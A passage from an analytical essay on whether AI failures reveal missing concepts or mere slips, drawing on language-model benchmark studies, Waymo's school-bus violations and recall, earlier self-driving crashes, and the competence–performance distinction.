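This argument is sound, but the definition is too strict to distinguish a missing concept from a slip, because it requires the model to be right about every text in X. A poet who miscounts the syllables in one poem out of a thousand doesn't match g either, but we would still say the poet knows what a haiku is. Whether a model's failures show a missing concept depends largely on how often it fails and on which cases.

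### Defining a concept and using it

Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, first had to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. These definitions served as the keystones, and the models got 94.2% of them right.

The models then had to use the concepts in three ways. In classification, a model had to say whether an example was an instance of the concept, for example, whether two words form a slant rhyme (a near rhyme). In generation, it had to produce an instance that met further conditions. In editing, it had to change an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one.

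The table shows how often the models failed after defining the concept correctly, as a simple average of the seven models' published rates.

| Domain | Concepts | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 12 | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 9 | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 11 | 35% | 16% | 29% |

For classification, the paper reports an overall rate of 0.55, which is double the share of wrong answers. The researchers doubled it so that a rate of 1 would mean guessing, since guessing would get half of these yes-or-no questions wrong. *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a LessWrong post, argues that this inflates the numbers and makes them harder to interpret. (The post also halves the generation and editing rates, but those were never doubled, so its figures for those two tasks are too low.) Even without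 the doubling, the models misclassified about 27% of the examples, which is a lot for systems that had just given the right definition.

But missing concepts don't explain the pattern of failures. The models were worst at recognising psychological biases and best at producing examples of them. If they lacked the concept of the sunk cost fallacy, for example, they should have had trouble with both tasks.

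The tasks may explain much of the pattern. For the psychological biases, models had to judge posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. The right answer was the one most of the three psychologists chose, and some of these cases must have been debatable. In game theory, a model might have to write a three-by-three table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes (outcomes where no player can do better without another doing worse). Someone who understands Pareto optimality could still get this wrong if they couldn't work it out on paper.

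It's also unclear how people would have done, because none took the test. The researchers give examples of mistakes they believe a person who understood the concept would not make, but they selected these examples. The LessWrong post points out that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. Its author still doubts that people would fail as often as the models did. That seems right for rhymes but less obvious for payoff tables.

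The researchers considered whether a correct definition is too weak a test of understanding. They repeated the analysis for models that had also classified some examples correctly. These models did only modestly better on further examples.

### Models that disagree with themselves

A model might have a wrong but consistent idea of a concept, like the pupil who writes 5-8-5 haikus. To test for this, the researchers asked nine models to produce examples and non-examples of each concept. They then showed each model its own output in a separate conversation and asked whether that output was an instance of the concept.

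On average, the models contradicted themselves 11% of the time. GPT-4o did so 32% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 31%. The rate was only 2% for DeepSeek-R1 and about 1.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini, both reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. (These figures are again half the published scores.) So this inconsistency was already rare in some models by early 2025.

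In another test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded their own answers. Claude wrote a question that began "My dad's grandpa and your mom's grandpa were brothers" and asked how the two people were related. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, then marked that answer wrong.

The models' grades were wrong in this way 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on potemkin understanding, because the test misses cases where a model wrongly approves its own mistake. But it's only a lower bound if every disagreement comes from misunderstanding the concept, and some could be slips by a model grading too strictly. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted themselves most often on the other consistency test but had two of the three lowest rates on this one, so the two tests probably don't measure the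 same thing.

### Changing the names and numbers

A team mostly from Apple had taken a different approach the year before. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, altered problems that models already solved well. They started with 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, and made 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. They also made versions with extra steps, and versions with a clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer. They tested 25 models, and the table shows four of the stronger ones (all figures are percentages of correct answers):

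| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the numbers in the problems lowered the models' scores more than changing the names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that some of the original problems had leaked into the models' training data. They also proposed that models can't reason logically and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training. But GPT-4o, one of the strongest models they tested, scored almost as well when the names and numbers changed.

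Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov argued in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) that several of the smaller drops in performance could be due to chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that this follows from the critics' assumptions but reject those assumptions. They think someone who really understands a problem should solve it whatever the people in it are called, so a model that solves only some versions already has a flaw.

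People make occasional mistakes too, though. Mirzadeh and colleagues believe that these are extremely rare on such simple problems, but they didn't test anyone.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the main experiment with 20 of the open models, and only eight showed a statistically significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which accounted for half of the remaining cases. For five of the eight models, the effect was no longer significant under any of four other prompt formats, which mainly changed how the worked examples before each problem were written. A significant result is hard to get with only 100 original problems, so the effect may not have disappeared completely. But if a model lacks a concept, rewriting the worked examples shouldn't help much.

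Arithmetic errors on larger numbers probably don't explain the whole drop in Gemma 2 9B's score. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the equations the model wrote and found that 98.9% were right on the original problems and 98.3% on the new versions. If each problem had four equations, that difference would lower the score by a little over two points, but it fell by about eight.

### Five small kiwis

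The irrelevant clauses hurt performance far more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Showing models eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant clause generally didn't fix this.

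A reader might reasonably assume that the problem mentions the small kiwis because they shouldn't count. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a LessWrong post about a March 2026 rerun, tests this explanation. Apple never released its problems with irrelevant clauses, so the post's author had Claude Opus 4.6 write new ones. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each clause was irrelevant, and only 117 of 945 passed.

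On the unfiltered problems, scores fell about as much as in the original study. On the 117 that passed the filter, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost at most two points, which could be chance. GPT-4o was also in the original study, so its smaller drop here is due to the choice of clauses, not newer training.

However, the filter may have removed some fair tests. The rejected clauses included one about the same bags holding 8 kilograms each last season and another about last month's sale price. Most people would ignore both. If a model selects the clearly irrelevant clauses, it may keep mainly those that rarely change models' answers.

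At least one of the original failures is also hard to blame on ambiguity. In that problem, Liam buys school supplies at listed current prices, with a note that prices were 10% lower last year. The question is how much he should pay now. The answer is $291, but o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90.

### How quickly a human lead can disappear

SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, including trick questions. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* explains that its makers wanted questions that are easy for people and hard for models. Nine people averaged 83.7%. An early version of the site listed o1-preview at 41.7%, and a later one listed Gemini 3 Pro Preview first at 76.4%. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 81.9%, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko.

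The SimpleBench site has since crossed out its claim that people outperform every tested model and the words "Still Surpasses" in its headline about everyday human reasoning. But the first sentence of the benchmark's introduction still describes a test on which people with a high-school education beat the best models.

The most recent scores come from *SimpleBench* (2026), a page by the browser company Tabbit, which recorded the leaderboard on 8 September but later couldn't recheck it. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 86.6%, GPT-6 Astra Pro 86.5% and GPT-6 Astra 83.6%.

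Those scores don't establish that the best models have overtaken people. The human average comes from 225 answers, 25 from each of nine participants, so it has a margin of error of at least five percentage points. For the same reason, Claude Fable 5's score of 81.9% was weak evidence that people were ahead. But the 42-point gap between people and o1-preview was far too large to be chance, and models closed it in about two years.

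### What still applies to the models of 2026

Recent models cope well with many of the changes that hurt older ones. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) altered problems from the AIME, a difficult American maths competition, in 13 ways. GPT-5.4's score fell by 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. Some open models, including Qwen3, fell to zero on certain changes to how the text was written. Some of these changes reversed or encoded the text, so the failures may have more to do with reading the problem than with mathematical concepts.

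A drop in scores is harder to dismiss when the problems' meaning has been changed. *GSM-SEM* (2026) reports that all 14 models tested, including some from the GPT-5 family, did significantly worse on school maths problems altered in this way. People had checked all the problems, so faulty questions are an unlikely cause. But changing a problem's meaning can also make it harder, and a lower score on a harder problem doesn't show that the model lacks a concept.

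The best remaining evidence of a conceptual gap comes from problems that have no answer. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) used the same 100 problems as the Apple team. OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did almost as well on problems with irrelevant sentences added as on the originals. When a problem left out essential information, all four models tested pointed this out at least 92% of the time. But when a problem rested on an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini pointed this out only 7% to 8% of the time, and usually did the arithmetic and gave a number instead.

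This failure to notice impossible premises is systematic, and o4-mini solved 98% of the unaltered problems. The instructions asked for a numerical answer, which may have discouraged objections, but the models still objected to missing information under the same instructions. Oddly, the weakest model, phi4-mini, noticed impossible premises 47% of the time. So the stronger models may have learned to go along with a strange premise, in which case they could have the concept and not use it. Asking them directly whether the premise was possible would help settle this.

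None of these four was a leading model by the time Golsefid published the results, and the models in the potemkin study were older still. That study's failure rates and the Apple team's scores are evidence about models from 2024 and early 2025. The argument about exams doesn't depend on those rates. A correct definition from a 2026 model is good evidence that it can use the concept only if people have checked that models of its kind can usually both define concepts and use them.

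## Can a self-driving fleet be safer than people and still mishandle a stopped school bus?

Waymo's driverless taxis are involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance. In the autumn of 2025, they also began driving past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, a small stop sign that swings out from the side, because a child may be about to cross the road.

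### Waymo's safety record

Waymo (2026) reports that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark over the 220 million driverless miles to March 2026. They had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, or about three where human drivers would have had about 50. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports 841 fewer injury crashes by 271 million miles. The result has been stable, since an earlier study summarised in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) found an 80% reduction at 7.1 million miles.

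The reduction varies by type of crash. The table shows some of the types in Waymo's figures up to March.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 340 | 13 | −96% |
| One vehicle runs into the back of another | 139 | 73 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 81 | 6 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 60 | 2 | −97% |
| With a cyclist | 56 | 9 | −84% |

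Rear-end crashes make up about 16% of human drivers' crashes but 46% of Waymo's. Their share is higher for Waymo because they fell by less than other types of crash, not because Waymo has more of them. Waymo's count includes crashes in which another driver hit a Waymo from behind.

Waymo adjusts the human benchmark for location but acknowledges that it can't adjust for time of day, and crashes are more frequent late at night. The benchmark also covers cars of every age. Insurance claims allow a tougher comparison, with drivers of the latest generation of cars. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than those drivers and 92% fewer than drivers in general, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

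According to Quartz, critics point out that the cars drive only on city roads Waymo has mapped in advance, and that the most serious crashes are too rare to give large counts. They also want more independent studies, because much of the data comes from Waymo or its partners.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's independent study found 68% fewer crashes overall. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives the reductions by city as 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Waymo's own figures for injury crashes, San Francisco has the largest reduction of any city, at 90%. The size of Waymo's advantage in a given city therefore depends a lot on which crashes a study counts and how it builds its benchmark.

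If the cars passed stopped school buses without hitting anyone, none of these figures would show it. Yarin and Anand (2026) make the more general point in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* that a ride can go badly wrong without a collision.

### The violations and the recall

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened its first investigation on 17 October 2025, after a media report from Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car approached the right side of the bus from a side street on 22 September and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, near children getting off, and down the other side, past the extended stop arm. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

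In November, the school district in Austin, Texas, sent Waymo a letter that listed 19 incidents and asked the company to keep its cars off the road during the hours when children usually travel to and from school. In an NHTSA email to Waymo, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked whether the company would comply, whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo decided on a recall but refused to suspend its service because it believed its recent software changes were sufficient.

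Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, lists 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

The violations continued. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and makes recommendations but can't impose rules, reconstructed one of them from video in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin stopped to pick up pupils on an undivided road with two lanes in each direction. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

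The car then sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did, and nobody crashed.

So remote staff played a part in at least one incident. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey questioned seven companies, including Waymo, and found that driverless cars still rely on remote workers in difficult situations. Waymo's published crash rates therefore measure the software and these workers together.

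On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to examine whether Waymo's fix for 2,895 vehicles was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was fully in place, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA kept the total confidential in its filing. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March", according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

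The query isn't a finding that the fix failed, and the word "most" is weaker evidence than it seems. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before Waymo finished the fix. The period since then is nearly a year, though schools were closed for some of it, and by June 2026 the fleet was driving more than four million miles a week. More incidents could therefore have happened after the fix than before it, even if the cars had become much less likely to pass a stopped school bus. But the January incident shows that the problem hadn't gone away.

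No Waymo car has reportedly hit anyone while passing a school bus. In a separate case in January, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB, the car was travelling at 17 miles per hour before it braked, and the child reported minor injuries. Using a model, Waymo estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour, faster than its car was moving at impact (Education Week, 2026).

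### What was missing?

To handle a stopped school bus correctly, a driver must recognise the bus and its signals, know that they mean stopping and staying stopped, and follow that rule even while other traffic moves. The evidence in the recall report points mainly to a failure to apply the rule.

Waymo's software is designed to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path. The fix prioritizes staying stopped for a school bus over clearing the path.

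So these cars had recognised the bus and had begun to do what the law requires. The software had something like the rule, but a different rule overrode it. A person who knows why traffic stops for a school bus would be unlikely to make this mistake, because they would understand that a waiting car isn't holding up a bus that is letting children off.

This explanation comes from Waymo, and it can't account for all of the incidents, whose cause the NTSB hasn't yet determined. On 12 January the difficulty was recognising the signals. The software hadn't settled the answer itself, so it sent the right question to a person and accepted a wrong answer. The question suggests that the software connects active signals with a duty to wait. For most of the other incidents after the fix, no cause is public.

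A stop sign on a school bus means something different from one on a post or in a crossing guard's hand. Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that he would expect a system that learns to drive entirely from examples to struggle with rare situations that have their own rules. He doesn't claim that this caused the violations.

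In another Waymo recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detects a flooded lane on a fast road and slows down but may not stop, which is again a failure to respond correctly to something it has detected. In a further Waymo recall, the car may enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. NHTSA says the planned remedy includes updating the software to detect when the car is in such a zone, so recognition seems to have been at least part of the problem.

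### Two earlier crashes

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she would go.

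The self-driving system never classified the woman crossing the road as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over, was looking at her phone.

Expecting pedestrians only at crosswalks is a better example of a missing concept than the school-bus fault. People cross roads wherever it suits them, so a driver with that expectation is wrong about what pedestrians do, not just unlucky on one occasion.

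The second crash happened in San Francisco in October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, owned by General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi tried to pull over and dragged the woman about 20 feet.

Pulling over is often sensible after a minor collision, because it clears the road for other traffic. As with Waymo and the school buses, the car followed a rule about keeping out of the way when it should have stayed still. Shortly before the crash, Cruise had also reported that its cars had fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers.

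### Counting encounters instead of miles

Suppose a system handles N independent cases without a single failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)^N

The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^N = 0.05 gives approximately

p = 3/N

when N is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 cases without a failure, for example, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%.

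In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied this reasoning to road deaths. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.09, times 100 million). That would take a hundred cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, about twelve and a half years. Waymo's fleet has now driven roughly that far, but this calculation would apply only if none of its crashes had been fatal.

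A fleet could meet RAND's standard and still fail to stop for school buses, because miles driven without encountering a school bus don't test whether the car can handle one. When testing competence with a specific concept, N has to be the number of encounters that require that concept.

Suppose a car meets a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles, and in one of every 50 of those encounters the car seems to be in another vehicle's way. Suppose also that Waymo installs new software, and the fleet then drives two million miles in a week with no failures.

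| What counts as a trial | Trials in the week | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| A mile | 2,000,000 | 0.00015% per mile |
| A stopped school bus | 200 | 1.5% per bus |
| A stopped school bus when the car seems to be in the way | 4 | 53% per bus |

(The last figure uses the exact formula because 3/N is too rough for four trials.) The perfect week is strong evidence about miles in general but almost no evidence about the situation in which Waymo's software went wrong. If the schools were closed that week, two million perfect miles would provide no evidence about school buses. The real frequencies may be quite different, but there will always be far fewer trials of a rare situation than miles driven.

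The fleet would need 30,000 encounters with stopped school buses without a failure to show that its cars fail at most once in 10,000. If a car meets one stopped bus every 10,000 miles, that is 300 million miles of driving. At four million miles a week, the fleet would take about a year and a half to drive that far, not counting school holidays, and its software would have to stay the same throughout. Developers can get answers sooner by staging these encounters on a test track or in simulation.

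Changes to the software also limit what past miles can show. Koopman argued in early 2026 that if the violations were new, Waymo had driven its earlier miles on different software, and that record hadn't predicted how the new version would treat school buses. The fleet passed 100 million miles in July, and by Waymo's account the behaviour appeared only with the August release.

Waymo's statement that it has had no citations since March needs a similar adjustment. If cameras and police catch only a share q of violations, N encounters without a citation give an upper bound of 3/(q × N) on the violation rate. If they catch one violation in five, the bound is five times as high as it would be if they caught them all. That share varies from place to place. Koopman points out that Austin has cameras on its school buses, whereas in Atlanta somebody has to see the violation and report it.

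Data on how often Waymo's cars encounter stopped school buses would also help settle whether they handle them worse than human drivers do. Koopman estimates very roughly that Waymo is perhaps ten times worse, while Waymo has said it was better than human drivers from the start. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass stopped school buses, but the recall report doesn't include the figures.

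Koopman also writes that a person who committed dozens of these violations would probably lose their licence. But Waymo equates 220 million miles with about 250 human lifetimes of driving, so at two million miles a week its software was covering more than two lifetimes of driving every week. A fair comparison with human drivers would count violations for each stopped school bus the vehicles encounter.

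### Are fewer injuries what matters?

A reader of Koopman's post asked whether it wouldn't be worth accepting driverless cars that are less safe in a few rare situations if they led to far fewer deaths and injuries overall. The reader also pointed out that ordinary drivers break traffic laws many times a day.

This is a good argument for allowing Waymo's cars on the road. In Austin, Waymo reports 0.70 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.35 for human drivers. If it had suspended its service at school times and its passengers had gone by ordinary car instead, these averages imply between two and three extra injury crashes per million miles. The number might have been different at those hours, but a suspension would probably have led to more injury crashes. It would also have kept Waymo's cars away from the buses while nobody knew whether the fix worked, so the district's request was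 reasonable too.

The argument is much weaker as a reason not to worry about the fault. Waymo could correct the software without giving up its advantage at intersections. An average over past miles is also a poor guide to the next release. Human drivers don't all start making the same mistake in the same month, but one release put this fault into about 3,000 cars.

The absence of collisions offers only limited reassurance. Austin has had at least 21 known incidents, counting the 19 in the district's letter and two in January. Even if none ended in a collision, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a collision per incident is about 13%. The true chance is surely far lower, because the cars can still detect pedestrians and brake while passing a bus, as Waymo says in the recall report. But a child can step out from in front of a bus too late for any driver to stop, and in one Austin incident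 a pupil was already crossing the road when the car drove on.

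## When does a failure show a missing concept rather than a slip?

People can fail at a task even when they understand the concepts involved. Human drivers pass stopped school buses too, and nobody concludes that they don't know what a school bus is. People make mistakes in long sums, and those who took SimpleBench got about one in six of its questions wrong. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of the same length look different because their arrowheads point in different directions. They still look different to someone who has just measured them and surely knows what "the same length" means.

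The best objection to treating failures as evidence of missing concepts is that if we excuse people for mistakes like these, we need a reason not to excuse machines. But the objection doesn't apply to every failure, since people sometimes fail because they lack a concept, as Emma did when her father asked for two crackers and she gave him all three.

### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's competence, or knowledge of the language, from performance, which is what the speaker actually says and understands. Most English speakers stumble over "The key the man the dog bit dropped was mine", which uses the same construction as "The man the dog bit was angry", but twice. Given a pencil and a minute, they can work out that the dog bit the man, who dropped the key. They know the rule but run out of memory while applying it. Extra time wouldn't help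 them with a Mandarin sentence if they had never learned any Mandarin.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that anyone comparing people with machines needs the distinction between performance and competence that psychologists already use for infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as though they knew nothing about gravity, but they may just have poor control of their hands. They stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface, so they do seem to expect things to fall. Chimpanzees can't speak English, but that might be because of their vocal tracts, so researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim among people who taught him sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, and this failure is much better evidence of a missing capacity for language than his inability to speak.

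Firestone suggests three ways to make tests of machines fairer. First, researchers can give the machine a human limitation. Image-recognition networks sometimes mistake a cat for a dog after changes to the picture that people can't see. When researchers put a model of the human retina in front of the networks, fooling them took changes so visible that people who glimpsed the picture also saw a dog. Second, researchers can give people a machine's limitation. Networks have to choose from a fixed list of labels, and they label some meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle". People who chose from the same labels agreed with the networks more often than chance. Third, researchers can suit the task to each participant, much as they reward rats with water and adults with money.

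Nine image-recognition networks stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, although they easily learned to judge whether two shapes were touching. On one same-or-different problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not clearly above chance after a million. Firestone accepts this as a real gap in those networks.

The addition errors look less like a missing concept when a person is held to the same conditions. Someone who had to write the answer to a 100-digit sum from left to right, with no working and no corrections, would also make many mistakes. But KataGo fell into the longest traps even when its search was extended to a billion visits.

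### Bias against machines

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, complain that researchers apply Chomsky's distinction to language models in only one direction. They readily suspect that a model got a right answer without competence, but seldom that it got a wrong answer despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf describe three things that can make a competent model fail:

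- The test may demand something extra. Some models do worse when a question asks them which sentence is better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", than when researchers simply check which one the model finds more probable.
- The model may have too little computation. One experimental model preferred the wrong word in a sentence about jars when it ran a few internal steps, and the right word when it ran more.
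- Another process may interfere. A network learning a kind of clock arithmetic had already developed a general method, but answers it had memorised earlier still got in the way until further training removed them.

Unequal preparation can also mislead. In one study, people beat language models on sentences with nested clauses, like the one about the key, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher gave models a few examples first, the models did as well as people or better.

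Someone can always find an excuse of this kind, so Millière and Rathkopf require that the extra demand be separate from the ability in question and that it actually make performance worse. They discuss a dispute about letter puzzles, where models did worse after researchers scrambled the alphabet. Critics concluded that the models couldn't reason by analogy in general. Defenders replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly. That is a reasonable defence of a model's ability to reason by analogy, but it wouldn't excuse failing a test of counting. Likewise, judging whether a ring of stones can survive is part of judging which groups are alive, so it isn't an extra demand on KataGo.

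Millière and Rathkopf also object to dismissing a method because people don't use it. They wouldn't fault Claude 3.5 Haiku just because its way of adding is unusual. They care whether a method is general, and Haiku's method may not be.

Judging people too generously has a similar effect. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of "anthropofabulation", which means scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) asks whether it is fair to ignore people's errors but count those of models. Researchers can either excuse both or count both under matched conditions. The studies of rhyme schemes and altered maths problems did neither, since they tested no people.

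In *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin suggest that, roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". This definition allows for failures of performance. When o4-mini calculated answers to problems with impossible premises, it may not have been "trying" to check the premise. That explanation doesn't apply to KataGo, because both its training and its search aim at winning. "Reliably" also allows for slips. A model that gets one carry in 1,800 wrong can still have the capability to carry, though some uses, such as accounting, might require more reliability.

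### Clever Hans and a machine with every answer

We can just as easily credit a system with a concept it doesn't have. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans had been watching for tiny movements that people unknowingly made when the taps reached the right number. More questions of the usual kind would only have improved his record. Similarly, a chess program that called every position in the Penrose set a draw would score 87%.

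The philosopher Ned Block gave an extreme example of this worry in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine whose programmers have stored every sensible conversation up to a certain length. Whatever anyone says to it, it looks up a conversation that begins that way and gives the next line. Block argued that such a machine would have no intelligence, however well it talked, so whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its behaviour.

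Block's machine is a difficulty for defining conceptual competence as an ability. Millière and Rathkopf say that a model with a giant table of memorised sums wouldn't be competent at addition, because it couldn't handle new sums. But Block's machine has an entry for every case within its limit, so no case within that limit is new to it.

In practice, nobody could build a table like that, because even a table of sums of two 100-digit numbers would need far more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. Clever Hans is the more practical warning because real systems do use shortcuts. An evaluator can often expose a shortcut by changing the test so that the shortcut no longer works.

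### Four tests

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a single test can neither establish a capacity nor rule it out. An evaluator can learn more by checking whether a system's errors cluster on the feature that defines the concept, whether they disappear when only that feature is removed, whether more time or search eliminates them, and whether a fix for some cases also works on others.

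*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) mentions unstable output, ambiguous wording and software that misreads the model's answer among the possible causes of a single error, and recommends looking for consistent patterns across similar questions. Suppose a model gets 20 of 1,000 questions wrong, and 50 of the 1,000 require a particular concept. If the errors fell at random, on average one would be among those 50, and four or more would be there only about 1.5% of the time. That figure applies only if the evaluator chose the concept before seeing the errors. If the test has 20 topics with 50 questions each, there is roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one topic will have four or more errors by luck alone.

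Slips can also cluster around one feature of a problem. People who add by hand probably slip more often in columns that carry, even though they know how to carry. Editing a case to remove only the relevant feature gives better evidence. If the answer becomes correct and the case is otherwise just as hard, time pressure and confusing instructions are unlikely to explain the original failure.

People do better on the sentence about the key when they have more time, which suggests that they already had the knowledge. Improvement with more time is ambiguous for a game program, because with enough search it can find by trial and error what a player with the concept sees at once. A failure that persists despite an enormous search is stronger evidence that the program lacks the concept.

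Training a system on its failures shows how general its learning is. Someone who understands why one ring of stones is in danger can defend other rings. If the training fixes only the cases it included and very similar ones, the system has probably not learned the concept. If a handful of examples fixes all the failures, the system probably had most of the ability already.

The table applies the tests to one failure from each domain.

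| Test | Large rings in Go | Blocked chess positions | Counting identical items | Stopped school buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do errors cluster on the feature? | Yes. Most of the successful attacks use rings. | Yes. Stockfish solved over 99% of the Lichess puzzles but 57% of the Penrose set. | No. They depend on length, and short strings need the same concept. | Unknown. Waymo hasn't published how many buses its cars handled correctly. |
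| Do they vanish without it? | Yes. Wu's edits broke the ring and corrected KataGo's judgement. | Not tested directly. | Not tested. Every string requires counting. | No public test. |
| Does more time or search help? | Sometimes, but not against the longest traps. | Barely. A hundred times the visits took AlphaZero from 41% to 45%. | Not usually. Reasoning left the typical limit unchanged. | Not in January, when the car stopped, asked for help and then drove on. |
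| Does a repair carry over? | Partly. New ring attacks still beat repaired programs. | AlphaZero's training carried over to close relatives but not to a new family. | Not tested. | Not fully. Violations continued after the fix. |

The Go results come closest to what we would expect from a missing concept, although search and repairs both helped somewhat. In chess, the answer depends on the engine. AlphaZero didn't transfer what it had learned, which suggests a missing concept, unless it had too few examples. Stockfish may detect a blockade but give more weight to a large material advantage.

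The counting failures look mostly like a limit on performance, except that one model's limit depended heavily on the separator between items, which has nothing to do with number. Too little information is public to judge the school bus case.

### When the right answer is inside the network

Some failures are hard to classify because the model contains the right information but gives the wrong answer. For example, when models miscounted short lists, researchers could usually still read the correct count from the models' internal activity.

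In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Freitas (2026) studied and altered the internal activity of TaxiGPT, a network trained on random walks through Manhattan. Freitas found that it represents streets and intersections, tracks its own position and uses a kind of compass that points to its goal. It makes mistakes because its representations of different intersections overlap and interfere, so it loses track of where it is. Other researchers had taken these mistakes as evidence that it had no coherent map of the city.

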